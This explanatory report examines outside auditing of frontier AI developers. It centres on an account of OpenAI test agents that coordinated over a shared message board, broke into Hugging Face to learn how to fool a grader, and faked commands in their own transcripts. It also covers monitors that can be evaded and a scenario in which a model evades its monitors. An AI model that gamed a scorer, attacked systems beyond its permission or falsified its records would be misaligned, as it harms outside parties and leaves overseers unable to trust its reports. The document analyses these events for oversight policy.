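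According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. METR also found that companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read his notes and brainstorming would have caught him almost immediately, which suggests that reading a model's written reasoning is a good way to catch misbehaviour.

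METR names no change that the four companies made in response to its report. Events at OpenAI suggest that the report had little effect there, at least at first. Seven weeks after METR published it, OpenAI restarted a set of hacking tests without monitors that read its agents' reasoning, though it already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the monitoring OpenAI introduced later would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

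### Six days inside OpenAI

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe what went wrong and how they investigated it. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

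The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, plus the complete contents of a message board the agents had built, which arrived late on the last day. On the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents who wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those.

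OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then used a simple search to collect about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. On the third visit, the investigators took another 100 random messages and linked 99 of them to agents in the enlarged collection. If those agents had written only 95 per cent of all messages, the chance of linking at least 99 would have been about 4 per cent (0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 0.037). Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that the collection covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity.

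The investigators couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Even if each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves.

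Sol was one of the two models in the attack, although it powered only about 5 per cent of the agents. Its analysis was often poor. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but couldn't rule it out.

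### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, a store they were allowed to install software from. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Impossible tasks were an important cause. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the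 test didn't include a transcript check, so the calculated flags would have been enough.

On the third visit the investigators also learned that some agents had falsified their own records. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained commands or results faked in this way. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful fakes would be harder to find.

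In a technical report published on the same day, OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' account, but both could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The discrepancy matters because a monitor that reads falsified logs may miss the behaviour it is supposed to catch. The investigators couldn't resolve it because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

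### What they were not allowed to examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. These dates excluded the agents' first message boards, which appeared in May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The seven agreed questions were about the agents' behaviour, so the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack or its plans to prevent another. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't run the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

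The most embarrassing facts about OpenAI were in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. On 27 June, for example, a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but no outsider had the job of finding out why the staff gave that advice or whether OpenAI had left out other warnings.

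The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review future investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, went further and asked for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

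OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

More worryingly, the investigators admitted in a footnote that concern about METR's relations with developers had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. METR depends on those relations, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. Since nobody was paying them, this supports the argument that the need for access alone can make an evaluator cautious. Their openness is also a good reason to trust the rest of the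 report.

### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI carried out much of its response before the outside investigators got involved. Its security staff detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Over the following days they cut research agents off from the internet and removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. By 23 July they had shut down almost all work with the family of models behind the attack, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. It didn't reach an agreement with METR and Redwood until 29 July, so their findings can't have caused these steps.

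OpenAI announced further changes by the end of August:

- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.
- It moved staff to security and safety work.
- It required monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests.
- For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

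These changes are much bigger than a repaired flaw, and the investigators could have influenced them, since OpenAI received their first draft on 1 August. OpenAI says their assessment "informed its own analysis" but doesn't attribute any particular change to it. The changes also have other obvious causes. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, which publicly reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI also had its own investigation and advice from CrowdStrike, a security firm, and it gives the abilities of its upcoming Astra model as a separate reason for stronger safeguards. A company in this position would probably have paused and added monitoring even without the investigators' visit.

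Public pressure may have made OpenAI act faster, but its effect is hard to separate from the attack's. The first shutdowns began before OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, so criticism of that role can't have caused them. Later measures came while journalists, customers and officials were watching. The invitation to METR and Redwood may have been partly a response to that attention.

The investigators clearly changed the evidence. They asked for wider data and showed that the first collection was missing most of the attack, and OpenAI then supplied a much better collection. Without their persistence, the published account would have relied on a selection covering less than a third of the activity and might not have mentioned the falsified records. They also showed that a developer could let outsiders read raw transcripts during a crisis, which may have made the November 2026 pilots easier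 to arrange.

### When the test does the damage

In the Hugging Face attack, an agent reached real computers from one of OpenAI's internal tests. The same can happen in an outside test if the evaluator uses a copy of a model without its usual safeguards and sets up the test environment badly.

Recent incidents support this worry. Misconfigured tests involving the security company Irregular came to light in the summer of 2026. The UK institute published an incident report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during hacking tests. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described the incidents involving Irregular and the institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

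OpenAI's description rules out one connection but doesn't establish who was at fault. A developer that supplies an unguarded model might blame the evaluator for leaving a route to the internet open, and the evaluator might reply that nobody had warned it what the model would do with one. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, so neither's account is enough. To settle the question, somebody else would need the configuration files, the agents' logs and the messages between the two companies.

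An evaluator that has had such an accident may also have to judge whether a developer contains its models properly while relying on that developer's goodwill over the evaluator's own failure. Anyone who accredits evaluators should therefore inspect their test environments as well as their methods. Models can escape from developers' own tests too, so the incidents aren't a good argument for abandoning outside tests, but each additional organisation that runs an unguarded model adds another place where it could get out.

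### Where the influence stopped

The table sorts the cases by the largest change that the outside finding can plausibly explain.

| Kind of change | Cases | Did the outside finding make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | Flaws that government testers found, such as those in ChatGPT Agent | Very probably |
| Better tests, evidence or documents | Fine-tuning tests for gpt-oss | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
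| | Transcripts of the Hugging Face attack | Yes |
| | Claude Opus 4's system card | Yes, because it included Apollo's advice |
| | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Unclear |
| Altered releases | Safeguards on GPT-5.5 | Probably, but the testers couldn't check the result |
| Delayed releases | None | |
| Stopped projects | None | |

METR's Frontier Risk Report isn't in the table because no company has publicly attributed a change to it. It may have had effects that the companies haven't disclosed.

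The empty rows matter most for a model that is too dangerous to release or to keep training. OpenAI stopped a project in July, but it did so because of the attack, before the investigators arrived. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 comes closer to filling one of these rows, because outsiders had found the flaw, but it happened after the launch and required a government order.

One explanation for the pattern is that the changes were easy to make. Developers readily accepted findings that they could act on in a day or a few weeks without giving up a product. We don't know whether they would reject advice that was harder to follow, because outsiders have rarely given any in public. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 is the main exception, but it applied to a version that Anthropic had little reason to sell. A real test would be an assessor objecting to the final version of a valuable model shortly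 before launch.

The public record also contains little evidence of whether commercial auditors influence developers. Neither METR nor the public institutes, which found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5, depend on developers' fees. Anthropic hired Apollo, but Apollo's advice had no clear effect on the release. Commercial auditors may have prompted fixes that their contracts keep confidential.

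## Influence without legal compulsion

An auditor with no legal power can still change what a developer does if the findings reach people the developer doesn't want to upset, such as customers, insurers, directors or employees. The developer's written promises can also help, because publicly breaking a promise is more embarrassing than ignoring advice.

### The right to publish

A finding reported only to the developer gives it no new reason to act. OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to the agents' message board about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the test continued. More knowledge inside the company would not necessarily have helped. An auditor's right to publish adverse findings therefore matters more than its right to look for them. A developer that expects an auditor to publish a problem also has a reason to fix it first.

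An auditor also needs the right to say that something is missing from a report. Suppose outsiders carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20, but the companies remove any mention of the problem from ten of those reports. Of the 90 reports that then mention no serious problem, ten are misleading, or about 11 per cent.

Now suppose auditors may state that a company removed something. Companies also remove harmless trade secrets from 20 of the 80 reports with no serious problem to disclose, so 30 of the 90 carry a notice. A third of those 30 omit a serious problem, and none of the other 60 do. Readers now know which reports to doubt, although a notice doesn't prove that a company is hiding a serious problem.

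METR and Redwood had no right to give such a notice after their summer pilot at OpenAI. The flaws they found included a way agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but CNA reports that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. Readers have to trust OpenAI about both the fixes and the redactions.

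Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval and challenge redactions as METR can.

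Publicity may have improved these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. The day before the announcement, METR proposed its own rules for timely publication. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The timing is consistent with publicity having had an effect, but Anthropic might have agreed to the terms anyway.

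A developer can avoid an unwelcome publication by choosing evaluators who accept stricter terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate what evaluators agree to. An opinion piece in Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what the public version should leave out. This would take the decision away from the developer, which has the most to hide, as long as the developer didn't also appoint the reviewer.

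Even publishing a report in full may achieve little if nobody acts on it. METR's November report on how fast Anthropic was developing its AI alarmed people in the field, and NPR reports that some are calling for new regulation, but their alarm doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down.

### When an auditor resigns

An auditor who can't publish a finding may still be able to resign publicly. In October 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers, and wrote that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". The company's shares fell by about a third in one day. A committee of directors later reported finding no evidence of misconduct by management, and a new auditor approved the accounts. A resignation can therefore badly hurt a company even when its accounts turn out to be acceptable.

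EY's departure hurt the company because a listed company needs audited accounts to stay on the stock exchange. If METR stops working with a frontier developer, the developer can keep operating, but the evaluators lose the access they need to find further problems.

Resignation is still useful as a last resort. A donor-funded evaluator would lose less by resigning than a firm that depends on fees, and a company that can redact a report will find it harder to hide a resignation. But if the contract also bars the evaluators from saying why they left, outsiders may assume the dispute was about money or scheduling. Evaluators should therefore secure the right to give a general reason for resigning before they start work.

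### Holding a company to its own rules

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an outsider check whether a developer is following its own safety framework. The developer wrote the rules, so it can't easily dismiss them as unreasonable. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to make companies comply more often and to reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage a company's reputation.

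A company that wants a review has to choose the reviewer, evidence, method and timing, and settle how much to disclose and how the findings will affect its decisions. The last choice matters most for the reviewer's influence. A reviewer who reports a breach a month after a model's release can only embarrass the company, but the company could agree beforehand not to release the model until the reviewer has finished.

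None of OpenAI's four November pilots is a review of this kind, as thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dispute in February 2026 suggests how such a review could have helped. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Before the launch, when OpenAI didn't yet have a release to defend, a reviewer could have asked what the rule meant.

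Some rules are worded so loosely that no one can break them. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional company, compares this document with OpenAI's main safety framework, the older Preparedness Framework. Under the older document, OpenAI works with third parties on tests, but under the newer one it only "may solicit and obtain input" from them.

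Rules can also be missing when a reviewer needs them. The Preparedness Framework specifies no safeguards for models at its highest level, "Critical", because OpenAI intended to write them before any model reached that level. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached it in hacking, but still hadn't updated the framework. A reviewer could have reported the omission, but would have had no standard for judging the safeguards OpenAI improvised.

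The biggest weakness is that the company can rewrite the rule. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise when it replaced its framework on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Conduct that would have broken the policy in January could therefore comply with it in March, and an honest reviewer would have to report that it complied. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

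Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to a careless one. This is a serious argument, and frameworks do need to change as people learn more. Some experts praised OpenAI's 2025 update. But the pause promise was most valuable when a rival was close behind, because a company is then most tempted to cut corners. As a compromise, developers could announce changes some weeks before they take effect, apply the old rules to models already in training, and let the reviewer publish an opinion on the change.

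### Insurers and customers

Boiler insurers could refuse to cover a dangerous boiler, and AI insurers could in principle refuse to cover a developer whose systems are dangerous. Many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI. A company whose ordinary policy excludes AI has a reason to buy a special policy, and the new insurer can demand an audit first.

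The AI Underwriting Company sells this combination. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for AI agents in areas such as security and reliability. Outside auditors check whether a company meets them, and passing helps it get insurance. Early customers include ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents. The standard may well make such products safer, but it doesn't specify when a frontier developer should stop training or using its most capable model.

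Insurers have less influence over companies that can pay claims themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

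A limit on cover also weakens an insurer's incentive to reduce the worst risks. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage in a year, and the policy pays at most $300 million. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $300,000. An audit that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage but reduce the insurer's expected loss by only $150,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay $1 million for it.

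Customers have had some success with narrower demands. Large companies often insist on an independent security report before they buy software, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have outside auditors examine their data security partly for this reason. If big customers also insisted on a serious safety audit, developers would probably get one. But a customer such as a bank mainly wants to know whether its own data are safe, and a developer could satisfy the bank without giving auditors access to an unreleased model.

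There is no publicly reported case of an insurer refusing cover, or a customer refusing a contract, because of an auditor's findings at a frontier developer. The most prominent use of purchasing power in 2026 was against a developer's restrictions. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A large customer can evidently put a developer under pressure, but it may want fewer restrictions.

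### What a board can do

At OpenAI, an assessor whose concerns managers don't address may be able to go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as Transluce can under its agreement. In 2024 OpenAI said that this committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up models on other occasions. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

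This is the best evidence from 2026 that safety concerns can delay a frontier release without a government order. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether an outside assessor's finding prompted either request. The lack of resistance might mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very demanding.

An unredacted report from an outsider could be especially useful to these directors. They work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, so they otherwise depend heavily on what the company tells them. They also have more freedom than most directors to act on bad news. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the directors of OpenAI's commercial company must consider only its mission, not its shareholders' profits, in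 decisions about safety and security.

However, the commercial company and the foundation have almost the same directors. As of September, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and two recent additions ran companies that were major OpenAI customers. Directors who know that a delay will hurt the business may find it hard to forget this when they change committees. Managers can also avoid a confrontation with the committee by telling it too little. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

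### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees to tell them which logs are missing or which tests nobody ran. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides of the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, but he denied sharing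 any intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get IT to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI said all three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that they had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

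Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't described the information or what the researchers did with it, and METR declined to comment. OpenAI may have legal reasons for its silence, and any company can dismiss an employee who gives away its secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator. But the dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI was right. CNBC quoted Balesni as writing that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

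Suppose five employees know about a problem, and each has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it to an auditor. If they decide independently, the auditor has an 83 per cent chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). If fear reduces each employee's chance to 5 per cent, the auditor's chance falls to 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a company can hide without explicitly ordering anyone to keep quiet.

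The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi replied that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that only costly signals could now reassure its staff. The rules for Apollo's November pilot make it clearer whom employees may talk to and when. But if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before a serious conversation, so the rules don't help an employee who fears the company's reaction.

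Employees can also put pressure on a developer directly, since its best researchers would be hard to replace. In July, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace and promised embedded evaluators after researchers left the company and voiced their fears. Their departures probably weren't his only reason, but they may have done more to advance outside auditing than any audit report had.

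### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to CNBC, it leaves each company responsible for making its own technology safe and earning its customers' trust. The companies agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies also agreed to internal controls and a board committee, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

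The agreement is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk the president's displeasure and bad press. That threat is hard to take very seriously because Trump has also praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

The accord may still have had some effect. According to ITPro, OpenAI wrote that its November pilots support its commitments under the accord. Anthropic also mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. But both companies had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before they signed. The accord probably matters more for the other signatories, whose leaders had made no such promise.

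The accord could even lower the standard. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but a company needs only some kind of outside auditor to meet the accord. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's November announcement cited the accord and left out Altman's pledge. A company can fully meet the weaker commitment and hope people forget that it promised more.

### A model the company wants to keep using

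Suppose a developer has a powerful new model that it hasn't released. Its researchers use thousands of copies to write code and run experiments, and managers believe the model has put them months ahead of rivals. An embedded auditor finds that the model sometimes evades its monitors and recommends that the company stop using it until the monitors improve. The company's safety team has seen the same evidence and considers the risk acceptable.

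The auditor may first have trouble making its warning public. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, it could publish the warning and say that the company disagreed. Under Transluce's terms with OpenAI, it could not publish any of its results on an internal-only model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would get the complete findings, but the public might never learn about the dispute.

The committee would then have to choose between two teams of experts without having experts of its own. It isn't clear that the committee could order the company to stop. The power OpenAI has described publicly is over releases. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the committee also oversees safety practices in "model development", which might include internal use. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't published the document that defines the committee's authority.

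The company's framework might not help either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models used internally, but its newer framework mostly covers models that outsiders can use. Even under the Preparedness Framework, the auditor would need to point to a specific rule that the company had broken, and honest people can disagree about whether the monitors are good enough. At Anthropic, managers could answer that a competitor is close behind.

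Insurers and customers would have little to refuse, since nobody is buying the model. They could threaten the company's other business, but only if they heard about the dispute. The accord wouldn't help, because the company has already hired an auditor. Employees could refuse to work with the model or warn people outside, but they would give up their best tool and perhaps their jobs.

The company would therefore probably keep using the model. OpenAI shut down a valuable family of models in July 2026, but only after its agents had broken into another company. An auditor who wants a shutdown before an accident has to persuade managers who have already heard and rejected the argument for it.

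Developers could improve the auditor's chances by agreeing to a procedure in advance. For example, a written objection from the auditor could restrict use of the model for ten working days while the board's committee hears both sides. If the committee lets the company continue, the company and the auditor would each publish a short explanation. To prevent an overcautious auditor from repeatedly halting work, the agreement could allow only one or two such objections per assessment. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, so a delay of this length is clearly feasible. But a developer that thought a two-week delay would lose it the lead could still cancel the agreement, and the auditor could only tell the public.

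## Audits required by law and licensed private verifiers

A developer can't cancel a legal requirement the way it can cancel an agreement with its auditor. By late 2026, Illinois had passed a law that requires yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California had passed two laws about the auditors. A bill in Congress went further and proposed licensed verifiers whose warnings could lead the government to suspend a model.

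### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an outside auditor every year. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

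The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's rules on safety frameworks. A company must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any major change. The framework has to cover the risks of models that only employees use. But the company writes the framework itself, and under this law Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, as long as it explained why.

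The auditor may be able to examine more than this suggests. The same part of the act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer that falsely claimed its model couldn't help a novice build such a weapon might therefore fail the audit even if it had fully followed its framework. It would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

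The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. It can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture would count. An auditor needs relevant experience but not a licence. A developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

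Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the developer's systems. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and keep the documents on its premises.

The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. The act entitles them only to a redacted version, even if they ask to see the report. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

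An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequence. The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the act gives nobody the power to halt a model. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $3 million is a little over two days' revenue.

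The act also protects employees who work on serious risks and report a danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't name the auditor as a recipient. This omission looks serious after the dismissals at OpenAI, because an employee who tells the auditor about a missing test may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

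### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

SB 813 creates an official status for auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO). *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose this status. Reasons for losing it will include conflicts of interest, poor records and false statements in an audit report. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. It must report to the legislature every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but not on what it found at any company.

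The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. A developer can ignore it completely.

AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates auditors, not developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with California law. An outsider hired to check whether a developer follows the safety framework that state law requires would probably have to register.

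Registered auditors may not review their own work or audit a company if another business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject matter for the developer in the past year. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job at the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as it ends.

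The report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Outsiders would find this very useful, but under the law, only the audited company receives the report.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act does not require audits, and Morrison Foerster notes that the Illinois act does. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, groups New York's amended law with California's 2025 law on frontier AI and parts of the EU's AI Act. These laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, but don't require an outsider to verify what they disclose.

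The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring audits. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code specifies when developers need independent assessments. Before releasing a model that could pose a systemic risk, a developer must test it internally and have qualified outsiders test it too.

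A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier, fully assessed one, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are understandable, since it would be wasteful to repeat every test after a minor update. But a developer partly judges for itself whether they apply, and a shortage of evaluators can let it avoid the test.

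The developer reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office, which can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

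### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues, giving it three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and that it was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need continuous assessment by a licensed IVO.

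The IVO would judge both whether the developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. It would have access to staff, systems and documents, and would cover internal use. At least every six months, it would send a report simultaneously to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response is adequate. If new evidence overturned an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to report this within a week, which would help when test results go out of date quickly.

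The bill defines an acceptable level of risk as one that the model's benefits outweigh. A model worth $50 billion to society that could cause a $10 trillion disaster would be acceptable if the probability of the disaster were below 0.5 per cent (50 ÷ 10,000). An IVO that estimates the probability at 0.1 per cent would pass the model, and one that estimates it at 1 per cent would fail it. Current tests can't settle which estimate is right, so the standard is less precise than it sounds.

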